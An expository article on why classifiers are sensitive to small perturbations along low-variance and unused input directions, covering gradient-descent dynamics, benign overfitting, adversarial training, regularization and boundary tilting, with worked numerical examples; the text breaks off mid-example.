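# Why neural networks are sensitive along low-variance and non-discriminative input directions

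## Variance, label information and what gradient descent can learn about a direction

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 pixel values, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of pixel changes in fixed proportions, such as brightening some pixels and darkening others. Along some directions, a change too faint for a person to see alters a neural network's predicted class, while along others a large change makes no difference. Much of the research on this difference in sensitivity looks for its cause in the training data, where some patterns vary a great deal from image to image and others hardly at all, and where only some patterns help to tell the classes apart.

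A network of this kind computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores tie. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to move it across a decision boundary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a conventional size limit for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each pixel value may change by at most 8/255 of its range. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) also requires that the change preserve the true class, because a new prediction is not a mistake if the perturbed image really shows a different class. A reference classifier, which for photographs is a person, judges the true class.

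*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) compares directions by their margins. The margin in a subspace is the length of the shortest perturbation within that subspace that changes the predicted class. When the margin is very large, the network is effectively invariant to perturbations in that subspace.

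### Variance and label information are different things

The covariance matrix of a data set records how its coordinates vary together. For n inputs xᵢ with mean x̄ it is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components. These directions are perpendicular, and the data's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along it.

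In a training set of four points in the plane, (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) have the label +1, and (3, −0.5) and (−3, −0.5) have the label −1. The variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 0.25 along the vertical one, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the axes are the principal components. The horizontal component accounts for 97 per cent of the total variance but is unrelated to the label, which the vertical component determines. Reducing the data to its leading component would therefore discard all the information about the label.

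The sensible classifier here uses the sign of the vertical coordinate. Its boundary is the horizontal axis, every point lies 0.5 away from it, and the margin along the horizontal direction is infinite. Moving (3, 0.5) down by 1 gives (3, −0.5), a training point of the other class. The prediction changes, as it should under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, so sensitivity along a low-variance direction is not in itself a defect.

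Real photographs behave somewhat like this toy example. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) projected images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, onto the leading principal components that hold 90 per cent of the pixel variance. A network trained and tested on these filtered images reached 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for one that used the trailing components, which hold only 20 per cent of the variance. (The two sets of components overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100 per cent.) Data sets whose images have no background were an exception to this pattern. Because each network saw only filtered images, the experiment shows which components contain label information, but not which directions a network relies on when it sees the whole image.

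A high-variance feature can also be informative about the label. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases. The presence of a beak varies little, but it separates the cases that wing length does not, such as a hummingbird and a large-winged insect.

### What a gradient step contains

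A linear model makes it possible to see exactly what training does along each direction. The model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x. Suppose that the training loss is half the average squared difference between score and label. Gradient descent with step size η then repeats the update

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The bracket is a single number, the current error on example i. Each step is therefore a sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors, so the training data can move w only within the span of those inputs.

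Now look at one principal component at a time, for data with mean zero. Write wₖ for the part of w along component k, and cₖ for the average product of the label and the input's coordinate along that component. The update becomes

wₖ ← wₖ − η (λₖ wₖ − cₖ).

The weight moves towards the resting value cₖ/λₖ, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλₖ. The variance λₖ sets the speed, and cₖ supplies the label information. With labels of ±1, the size of cₖ cannot exceed the square root of λₖ, so cₖ is small along any direction in which the data hardly varies, even if that direction predicts the label perfectly.

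In the four-point example, start from a horizontal weight of 1 and a vertical weight of 0, with a step size of 0.1.

- Horizontally, λ is 9 and c is 0. The initial weight is harmful, because it adds a large error of varying sign to every prediction, and gradient descent removes it quickly: 0.1 after one step, 0.001 after three.
- Vertically, λ is 0.25 and c is 0.5, the largest value that this variance allows. The weight should reach 2, but it takes 28 steps to get halfway. A much larger step size would not help, since above about 0.22 the horizontal weight diverges.

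A third coordinate that is zero in all four points is an unused direction. Its λ and c are both 0, so the update is 0 and the weight keeps its initial value a. Once the other weights have settled, every training point has a score of +1 or −1, and moving it by 1/|a| along the third coordinate can bring the score to zero. The distance to the boundary along this coordinate is therefore 1 if a = 1 and 100 if a = 0.01. The two models make identical predictions on all the training data, so they have the same training loss.

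The difference between an unused direction and one with very little variance is a matter of degree. If the third coordinate carried noise unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its variance would be 0.0001, and about 90 per cent of the initial weight would remain after 10,000 steps. Gradient descent would remove that weight given enough steps, but training usually stops first.

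Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve this system in continuous time and reach the same result. Each component evolves independently at a speed set by its eigenvalue, and the components with eigenvalue zero form what they call a "frozen subspace". *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that small initial weights keep these frozen directions' contribution to the output negligible.

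The argument also holds for the logistic loss, which classifiers use more often than squared error and which penalises a low score for the correct class. Its gradient is again an average of inputs. Haldar and colleagues write it as the average of −y·x·σ(−y·z), where z is the score and σ is the S-shaped function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so badly classified examples count for more. With all weights at zero, the horizontal contributions of the four points cancel exactly. If the horizontal weight is 1 instead, the two points that it misclassifies outweigh the other two by about twenty to one, and the combined push on that weight is −1.36, against +0.25 on the vertical weight. Because the inputs vary strongly in the horizontal direction, a useless weight there raises the loss, so gradient descent removes it.

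Several authors have used the fact that updates stay within the span of the data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) notes that each step of stochastic gradient descent on a single example subtracts a multiple of that example's input from the weights. If the weights start at zero, the final weight vector w is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. *Fit without fear* (2021) adds that for linear regression with more weights than examples, the endpoint is the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the linear model with the smallest Euclidean weight norm among those that fit the training data exactly. Any part of w outside the span would increase the norm without improving the fit to the training data.

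Weights that start at random values do have such a part, and Suggala and colleagues show that it can leave a classifier vulnerable to adversarial changes. Their data fills k of d dimensions and has zero variance in the rest. From a random Gaussian start, gradient descent reaches a linear classifier with the best possible accuracy on ordinary inputs, yet with high probability an adversary can change its prediction on at least 95 per cent of them. The change needed per coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k), where d − k is the number of unused dimensions. The total Euclidean length of the change does not shrink, because the change is spread over more coordinates, so how serious the vulnerability seems depends on how one measures the change.

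The same result holds in the first layer of a fully connected network. Each unit begins with a weighted sum of the input, so the gradient for its weights is again a sum of training inputs, and gradient descent does not change the component of the weights orthogonal to the data. Some common practices weaken this result. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, so it shrinks this component as well. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, which can take an update out of the span of the training inputs. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over the image, so their updates lie in the span of image patches, and a pattern absent from the images as wholes may still be built from patches that are present.

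The table lists the four combinations of variance and label information and includes unused directions as the limiting case. The third column holds for the linear model without weight decay.

| Variance along the direction | Label information | Effect of gradient descent on the weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Reaches a useful value quickly | Wing length, for birds and insects |
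| High | No | Falls to zero quickly | The horizontal axis of the four-point data |
| Low | Yes | Grows slowly, often towards a large value | Presence of a beak |
| Low | No | Decays slowly, so much of the initial weight may remain | Faint noise |
| None (unused) | None available | Keeps its initial value | A pixel that is black in every training image |

A direction is informative to a linear model only if it correlates with the label. For deep networks, "label information" must also include patterns without such a correlation, because these networks can use them. For example, one class may lie in the middle of a direction's range and the other at both ends.

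### How concentrated image data is

The lower rows of the table matter because image data does not spread evenly over its dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) computed the principal components of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Input dimensions | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
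|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

For CIFAR-10, the 97 per cent or so of components with the lowest variance together account for about a tenth of the total. Salvatore and colleagues measure dimensionality with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of dimensions when all eigenvalues are the same and falls to 1 when a single one dominates; for the four-point data it is 1.06. They obtain about 10 for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, and about 20 for an ImageNet class in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Because the ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, it can be as low as 10 even when the data vary slightly in many other directions. Most of the other directions here do have some variance, and the TinyImageNet result suggests that they should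 not be treated as noise.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Judging by the linear model, a network's response to an uninformative direction should depend on how much the data varies along it. Studies of actual networks seem to contradict each other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hold that deep networks create boundaries only along discriminative directions, those that carry information about the label, and are approximately invariant along all others. Melamed and colleagues prove that two-layer networks stay sensitive along directions that the training data never uses, which therefore cannot be informative. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also found boundaries close by in many directions. They followed up to 50 perpendicular directions from each test image, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction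 to the next. They did not sort those directions by the variance of the data.

Part of the conflict comes from terminology. In the synthetic test behind the claim of invariance, one direction out of 100 determines the label and the other 99 carry substantial random noise, which puts them in the second row of the table. The directions in the proof of Melamed and colleagues belong in the last row. The two groups also use "off-manifold", meaning away from the low-dimensional set near which the data lies, differently. Melamed and colleagues apply it to unused directions, while Haldar and colleagues apply it to low-variance ones, including those that carry label information.

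Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with all high-frequency detail removed. The trained network was invariant to high frequencies, even though its training data had no variance there. By the span argument alone, training should have left the network's initial response to those frequencies unchanged. Either that response was already small, or something in the architecture or training procedure suppressed it.

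## Linear regression: noise fitted along small-eigenvalue directions

In the examples so far, the inputs determined the labels exactly, and any useless weight was left over from the start of training. Real labels also contain errors and variation that a model cannot predict. When a model fits this noise, training adds weight along directions unrelated to the label, with the largest additions along the directions in which the data varies least.

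For linear regression, one can calculate how much noise the model fits along small-eigenvalue directions. Suppose each label is y = w\*·x + u, where w\* is the vector of true weights and u is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The fitted model predicts w·x.

### The weight norm as a measure of sensitivity

An adversary adds a perturbation δ of Euclidean length at most ε to the input, which changes the prediction by w·δ. The change reaches its largest size, ε‖w‖, when δ points along w or directly against it, and one of these two choices adds to whatever error the model already makes. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

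max (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, average this loss over test inputs. The average always lies between R + ε²‖w‖² and 2(R + ε²‖w‖²), where R is the average squared error on unperturbed inputs, or clean error.

The two terms of this sum depend differently on the variance along each direction. If the model's weight along principal component k is wrong by dₖ, the clean error rises by λₖdₖ², which is small when the data varies little along that component. The norm counts the weight along every component equally. A large mistaken weight on a low-variance component can therefore greatly increase the error under attack while barely changing the clean error.

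### Least squares with plenty of data

The resting value of the weight along component k is still cₖ/λₖ, but with noisy labels and n training examples the average product of label and coordinate becomes

cₖ = λₖw\*ₖ + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢxᵢₖ.

The last term is a chance correlation between the noise and the coordinate. Over repeated samples it has mean zero and variance s²λₖ/n. Dividing by λₖ gives the fitted weight, which equals the true weight plus an error with variance s²/(nλₖ). The clean error rises by λₖ times this variance, which is s²/n regardless of the eigenvalue.

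With n = 1,000 and s = 1, the weight is typically wrong by 0.03 along a component with eigenvalue 1 and by 3.2 along a component with eigenvalue 0.0001. Each weight error adds 0.001 to the clean error, because the data's standard deviation is 1 along the first component and only 0.01 along the second, so both typically change the prediction by about 0.03. But when an input is perturbed by a length of 0.1, the weight error shifts the prediction by 0.003 along the first component and by 0.32 along the second, where the perturbation is ten standard deviations long.

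In Ribeiro and Schön's general formulas, label noise adds (s²/n)·tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) to the clean error and (s²/n)·tr(Σ̂⁺) to the expected squared weight norm, where Σ is the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix and Σ̂⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. With plenty of data, the first trace is roughly the number of directions. The second is the sum of the reciprocals of their eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalues contribute the most.

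For a low-variance direction without label information, gradient descent thus slowly replaces the initial weight with a random one that may be much larger.

### Interpolating noise with a million small directions

When there are more directions than training examples, a linear model can fit every noisy label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is then

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels. Suppose that the data has one leading component with eigenvalue 1 and a true weight of 1, followed by a million components with eigenvalue 0.00001 and a true weight of 0. Again n = 1,000 and s = 1.

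The small components have a total variance of 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, so the part of each input along them has a squared length of about 10. These parts are almost perpendicular to one another because they are only a thousand random vectors in a million dimensions. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise uᵢ of example i by adding (uᵢ/10) times the small-component part of xᵢ to the weights. This changes the prediction by about uᵢ on example i and by almost nothing on any other input.

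The thousand additions together have a squared norm of about 1,000/10 = 100, so the weight norm is about 10. They cause a clean error of only 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001. Each of the million weights has a typical size of 0.01, far smaller than the single weight of 3.2 in the least-squares example, but an attack uses all of them at once. A perturbation of length 0.1 along w shifts the prediction by 1, as much as the noise in a label. It changes each coordinate by about 3 per cent of the data's standard deviation in that coordinate, so every coordinate stays within the data's normal range. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction would typically shift the prediction by 0.001.

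Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when such a fit is harmless on clean data. Their answer depends on where the tail of small eigenvalues begins. It begins after the first k\* components, where k\* is the smallest k for which the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, divided by the largest of them, is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise then costs

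s²(k\*/n + n/R),

where R is the participation ratio of the tail, the same measure of dimensionality that Salvatore and colleagues applied to images. In the example k\* = 1 and R is a million, so both terms equal 0.001. Overfitting is benign when this cost is small and the fit also preserves the true weights, which requires the tail's total variance to be small compared with n.

Few fixed spectra are benign. Bartlett and colleagues show that, among infinite sequences of eigenvalues that fall as 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. In a finite space with far more dimensions than examples, adding a little noise equally in all directions is enough to make the spectrum benign, even if the original eigenvalues fall very fast.

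As a weighted sum of training inputs, the interpolator has no weight on unused directions. Gradient descent reaches it from a start at zero, whereas from other initial weights w₀ it ends at

w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀),

which keeps the whole part of w₀ perpendicular to the training inputs. In the example, the thousand inputs span at most a thousand of the million or so dimensions. If each initial weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, then w₀ has norm 10, almost all of it survives training, and the final norm rises from about 10 to about 14. This adds another 0.001 to the clean error. In directions that are truly unused it would add nothing, so clean test data could not reveal it.

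### Benign overfitting under attack

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the example is typical. They assume that the overfitting is benign, that the true weights have finite norm, and that the noise variance s² is large compared with T/n, where T is the total variance of the tail. As n grows, the interpolator's clean error then approaches that of the true model, while its adversarial error grows without limit for any fixed ε. The proof bounds the squared weight norm from below by a constant times

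n·s²/T.

In the example T = 10, and this expression gives the 100 found above.

The result depends on label noise. Hao and Zhang point out that without it, the interpolator is the projection of w\* onto the span of the training inputs, so it cannot be longer than w\*. When they extend the theorem to very wide two-layer networks, the noise term also includes any part of the label that the model class cannot represent.

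This setting differs considerably from image classification. CIFAR-10 has many more images than dimensions, so a linear model on raw pixels generally cannot interpolate noisy labels, and the least-squares calculation describes it better. The network version of the theorem also requires more input dimensions than examples. In a linear model on raw data with far more dimensions than examples, the adversary can perturb many more coordinates than there are training examples. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) considers this unrealistic and instead studies low-dimensional inputs mapped to many features, where the adversary controls only the inputs.

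Two results from 2026 do not require high-dimensional inputs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study all methods that fit the training labels exactly or nearly exactly, assuming a smooth true function and inputs that fill a cube of fixed dimension. An adversary can move a test input onto a nearby training input, where the model must reproduce its noisy label. The best achievable adversarial error therefore includes an extra term for the largest label noise within the adversary's reach. More data makes this worse because more training inputs come within reach, which they call the "curse of sample size". The extra term no longer matters if the method is allowed to miss each label by a large enough margin.

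Their inputs vary substantially in every direction, so fitted noise can cause sensitivity without any small eigenvalues. The mechanism differs from the one in the million-direction example, where training inputs lie about 4.5 apart and a perturbation of length 0.1 reaches none of them. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for a model of wide networks in fixed dimension. The adversarial error of the minimum-norm interpolant diverges, and robustness already degrades once gradient descent has run for longer than n^(1 + 6/d), where d is the input dimension.

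### Adversarial training can return the same interpolator

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss on the training data instead of the ordinary loss. One would expect it to avoid a model as sensitive as the interpolator. Yet Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial training loss for every radius up to a positive threshold, and for no radius above it. For Euclidean attacks the threshold is

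‖w‖ / (n · maxᵢ|aᵢ|), with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In the million-direction example, the threshold is about 0.03, so adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 returns the interpolator. A perturbation of length 0.02 can shift the interpolator's predictions by 0.2, but it can shift the true model's predictions by only 0.02.

The two theorems can both hold because they concern different data. On the training set the interpolator has no clean error, so its worst-case loss at radius 0.02 is (0.02 × 10)² = 0.04, while the true model's is about 1.03 because it does not fit the noise. On new inputs the interpolator's worst-case loss is about 1.36, compared with 1.03 for the true model. Ribeiro and colleagues also bound the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and clean test errors. For an interpolator this bound simplifies to ε‖w‖, so it guarantees robustness only if the weight norm is small.

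The norm often is small, and it can shrink as the number of features grows. In their experiments, which included wheat genetics and a diabetes data set, the threshold rose relative to the size of the inputs as they added features, and the interpolator became more robust. Ribeiro and Schön give a formula for m uncorrelated features of variance 1, with m greater than n:

‖w‖² ≈ ‖w\*‖²·n/m + s²/(m/n − 1).

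This agrees with the bound of Hao and Zhang. Each new feature adds 1 to the tail's total variance T, so n·s²/T falls as m grows. But the fit also recovers less of the true weights. With ten features per example and ‖w\*‖ = s = 1, the squared norm of the fitted weights is 0.21, but the clean error exceeds the true model's by 1.01, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every input. The interpolator is robust here because it has learned very little. It keeps the signal only if T is small compared with n, and then fitting the noise makes the weight norm large.

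The effect of extra features also depends on how one measures a perturbation. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε, the prediction can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Ribeiro and Schön simulated inputs that are noisy observations of 20 hidden variables, with 200 training examples. As they added features, the clean error kept falling and the model became more robust to Euclidean attacks. However, its error under per-coordinate attacks grew, because many small weights can have a modest Euclidean norm but a large absolute sum.

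Some of the growth under per-coordinate attack comes from keeping ε fixed while shrinking the features as their number rises. Dividing all inputs by a constant and multiplying the weights by it leaves every prediction on clean inputs unchanged, but a perturbation of fixed size then changes the prediction more.

An interpolator that minimises ‖w‖₁ would be the natural match for per-coordinate attacks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends benign overfitting to minimum-ℓp-norm interpolators with p > 1, which excludes the ‖w‖₁ case.

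### When the true model is itself sensitive

Large weights can come from the true model as well as from noise. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, show that the true weights can be far from the most robust choice. Suppose that the label depends on two components, one with variance 1 and weight 1, the other with variance 0.0001 and weight 10. The second component accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the label, but it raises the norm of the true weights from 1 to about 10. Under perturbations of length 0.1, the true model's adversarial error is 1.01. Dropping the second component raises the clean error from 0 to 0.01 but lowers the adversarial error to 0.036. By their formula, the true model stops being optimal once the perturbations are longer than about 0.008.

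Whether this is a defect depends on the definition of adversarial error. Scetbon and Dohmatob compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the true value at the original input. But if moving along the second component changes the true value, the true model's prediction should change too, and under the definition of Suggala and colleagues this change would not count as an error.

With the original value as the target, the most robust linear model has a simple form. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove that it multiplies each true weight by

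λₖ/(λₖ + ρ)

for some ρ that depends on ε. Below one radius ρ is zero and the true model is best, and above a second radius the best model predicts zero everywhere. In the two-component example these radii are 0.008 and about 1.25.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, a second paper with the same main title, show that ρ = ε² is within a constant factor of the best choice. The model should therefore keep most of its weight along directions where the data's standard deviation is larger than the perturbation length ε, and give up most of it where the standard deviation is smaller, even if those directions carry label information. In the example with ε = 0.1, the weight of 1 becomes 0.99 and the weight of 10 becomes 0.1. The paper also shows that, up to constant factors, robustness does not conflict with accuracy if the clean error of this shrunken model is acceptable.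 In the example, that error is about 1 per cent of the variance of the output.

### Ridge regularization and early stopping

Ridge regression applies the same kind of shrinkage to fitted weights by adding ρ‖w‖² to the average squared training error. Early stopping has a similar effect without changing the loss. After training time t (the step size times the number of steps), gradient descent from zero has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λₖt) of the distance to the final weight along component k, so the weights along directions with eigenvalues well below 1/t have hardly moved.

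The table compares these methods on the million-direction example. The clean error is the amount by which a method's error exceeds the true model's, and the last column gives the largest shift in the prediction that a perturbation of length 0.1 can cause.

| Model | Weight norm | Excess clean error | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 10 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
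| Ridge with ρ = 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Gradient descent stopped at t = 10 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Least squares on the leading component only | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Early stopping works well because the signal and the noise occupy directions with very different variances. In a sample of 1,000, the tail's total variance of 10 is spread over about a thousand directions, each with a sample variance of 0.01. At t = 10, gradient descent has fitted the leading component almost completely but only about a tenth of the noise. Ridge regression reduces the noise by a similar amount but also shrinks the useful weight to 0.9.

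Hao and Zhang prove that ridge regression cannot always solve the problem this well. Their second theorem also assumes that the eigenvalues and the true weights both fall off slowly and that the noise is not too large. Then, as n grows, every choice of ρ leads either to an unbounded adversarial error or to a clean error that is larger than the interpolator's by an unbounded factor. Because the interpolator's clean error itself tends to zero, a ridge model can count as a failure even if its clean error also tends to zero, but more slowly. In one of their examples that meets these conditions, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over exp(n^(3/4)) directions, or about 10⁷⁷ when n is 1,000.

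The theorem does not apply to the million-direction example because all of the example's true weight lies on one component. Hao and Zhang note that when the eigenvalues or the true weights fall off quickly, keeping only the leading components gives both accuracy and robustness. They add that one rarely knows enough about the eigenvalues to choose how many components to keep.

Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a more favourable result for early stopping in the limit of unlimited data, where label noise has no effect. Stopping at time t is roughly equivalent to ridge regression with ρ proportional to 1/t. At the best stopping time, the adversarial error under Euclidean attacks is at most 1.6862 times the lowest error any linear model can achieve. That time depends on ε and the true weights, so in practice one would have to estimate it.

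The guarantee fails when the adversary's budget differs between directions. In one counterexample, the data varies equally along two directions, so gradient descent learns both at the same rate, but the adversary can perturb the inputs much further along one of them. A robust model would drop the weight on that direction and keep the weight on the other, but no stopping time achieves this. Rescaling the inputs to match the adversary's budget before training restores the guarantee but requires knowing in advance which directions the adversary will use.

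## Tilting a decision boundary without changing its accuracy

A linear regression model can have large weights on low-variance directions with hardly any effect on its clean error. Classification constrains such weights even less, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each natural input falls. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a boundary has to separate the classes where the data lies, but also extends through the rest of the input space. If it crosses the data at a shallow angle, it stays close to the inputs on both sides, so a short step off the data reaches it. They use the term "boundary tilting" for the change to a shallower angle.

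They proposed this as an alternative to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linear models in many dimensions are vulnerable because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin object that the score of the original image is a sum over the same pixels, so it grows just as fast. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Its error rate was 2.7 per cent at both sizes. The perturbation length needed to fool it on 99 per cent of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the length of a typical image grows by a similar factor, and the perturbations looked about equally strong.

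### Adding weight along an unused direction

The simplest version of the argument comes from Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. Take a linear classifier that predicts the class from the sign of w·x, and suppose that some direction u of length 1 satisfies u·x = 0 for every natural input x. Now replace the weights w by w + ku, where k is any number. For every natural input,

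(w + ku)·x = w·x + k(u·x) = w·x.

The new classifier gives each natural input exactly the same score as the old one, so no test on natural data can tell them apart. But the distance from x to the boundary is now

|w·x| / ‖w + ku‖.

As k grows, the numerator stays fixed and the denominator increases without limit, so the distance shrinks towards zero for all natural inputs at once.

For example, let the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the label +1, and let (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) have the label −1. The weights w = (1, 0) classify all four correctly, and their boundary is the vertical axis. Every point has a vertical coordinate of 0, so adding k times the vertical direction u = (0, 1) to the weights leaves the scores at 1, 3, −1 and −3. But for any nonzero k, the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + k²).

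With k = 10, the nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10). Moving twice as far in the same direction, to about (0.98, −0.20), changes the score to −1, so the classifier is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. Nearly all of this movement is vertical, the direction in which the data does not vary.

Real data often varies slightly along u. Suppose the vertical coordinates in the example contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Tilting then has a drawback, because it adds this noise, multiplied by k, to the score.

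| Tilt k | Angle of tilt | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Error rate with vertical noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 84° | 0.10 | practically 0 |
| 30 | 88° | 0.033 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.010 | 8% |

The boundary can come within a few standard deviations of the data, measured along u, with almost no loss of accuracy. At about one standard deviation, natural noise starts to push inputs across it. When the variance along u is smaller, a classifier can therefore be vulnerable to shorter perturbations without losing accuracy.

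Tanay and Griffin give a formula for the cost when the data follows a normal distribution centred on the boundary. Let v be the variance along u and v₀ the variance along the part of the weight vector perpendicular to u. Tilting from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ changes the predicted class of a fraction

(1/π) · [arctan(√(v/v₀)·tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/v₀)·tan θ₁)]

of the inputs. If v is a millionth of v₀, tilting from 9° to 81° changes 0.2 per cent of the predictions and makes the typical distance to the boundary about six times shorter. This distribution is less forgiving than the four points because it has no gap between the classes, so some inputs lie right next to the boundary from the start. With the same variances, an upright boundary tilted by k = 1,000 would change a quarter of all predictions.

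Tanay and colleagues conclude that low-variance components in the data are a "sufficient condition" for adversarial vulnerabilities to exist. "Exist" here means that for any accurate linear classifier on such data, there is another that makes nearly the same predictions on natural inputs but has a boundary much closer to them.

### Building the vulnerability into trained models

To try the construction on real images, Tanay and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. For u they took the last principal component of the training images. MNIST digits never reach the outermost pixels, so the images do not vary along patterns of those pixels. They made five classifiers with k ranging from 0 to 100. All five had an error rate of 2.0 per cent on test digits, but the perturbation that made a classifier label a 3 as a 7 became fainter as k increased.

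The same idea works in a network with several layers. Tanay and colleagues considered a fully connected network trained on all ten MNIST digits and added a unit to each hidden layer to carry only the value p of the top left pixel. The last layer adds kp to the score for the digit 0. This pixel is black in natural digits, so p is 0 and the scores don't change. But if k is 1,000 and the predicted digit's score is 5 higher than the score for 0, raising p to just over 0.005 makes the network predict 0.

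This version needs extra units and a pixel that is always black, which few data sets have. Tanay and colleagues needed neither in an experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They took a trained network with four fully connected layers and changed only the first layer's weights. They computed the principal components of the images and of the first layer's outputs, then connected the 32 lowest-variance input components to the 32 highest-variance output components. The weight was 40 for the leading output component and proportionally smaller for the others. A step of length 0.1 along the last input component therefore moved the layer's output by 4 along its leading component.

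The altered network kept its test accuracy of 92.0 per cent. Over 1,000 test images, the median length of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. These lengths are somewhat greater than the distance to the boundary, because the attack continued until the network assigned 95 per cent confidence to the wrong class. The amount of tilt had to suit the data, because altering too many directions or using too large a weight reduced performance on natural images.

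Convolutional networks are harder to alter in this way. Their first layers apply small filters, which have too few input dimensions to be tilted much, and small changes to the image often cannot move a later layer's output along a flat direction. Tanay and colleagues therefore used training instead on CIFAR-10. They found that a convolutional network can learn to recognise a faint signal placed in the last principal components, even when only 0.1 per cent of the training images contain it.

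### Free gradients away from a curved data set

The linear construction requires a direction that is flat for the whole data set. Natural data may instead lie near a curved surface, which can extend in every direction overall and still have directions perpendicular to it at each point. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a nonlinear counterpart for this case. Let S be a smooth surface of dimension d in a space of higher dimension D, containing all its limit points. Let f be any smooth function on S, and choose at each point of S a vector v perpendicular to the surface, varying smoothly from point to point. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole space such that, at every point of S,

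F = f and ∇F = ∇f + v,

where ∇f is the gradient of f along the surface. The values of a function on the data thus fix its gradient along the data but put no constraint on its gradient perpendicular to it.

The proof applies the linear construction locally. Near each point of S, one can choose coordinates in which S is flat, extend f to be constant perpendicular to S, and add a term that is zero on S and has slope v away from it. Smooth weights that sum to 1 everywhere then blend these local extensions into one function. Because the extensions all equal f on S, blending them changes neither the values nor the gradients there.

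A circle shows what the theorem adds to the linear case. Suppose that the data lies on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that the label is the sign of the horizontal coordinate x. The data varies equally in all directions of the plane, so principal component analysis finds no low-variance direction at all. Yet the scores

x and x + (k/2)(x² + y² − 1)

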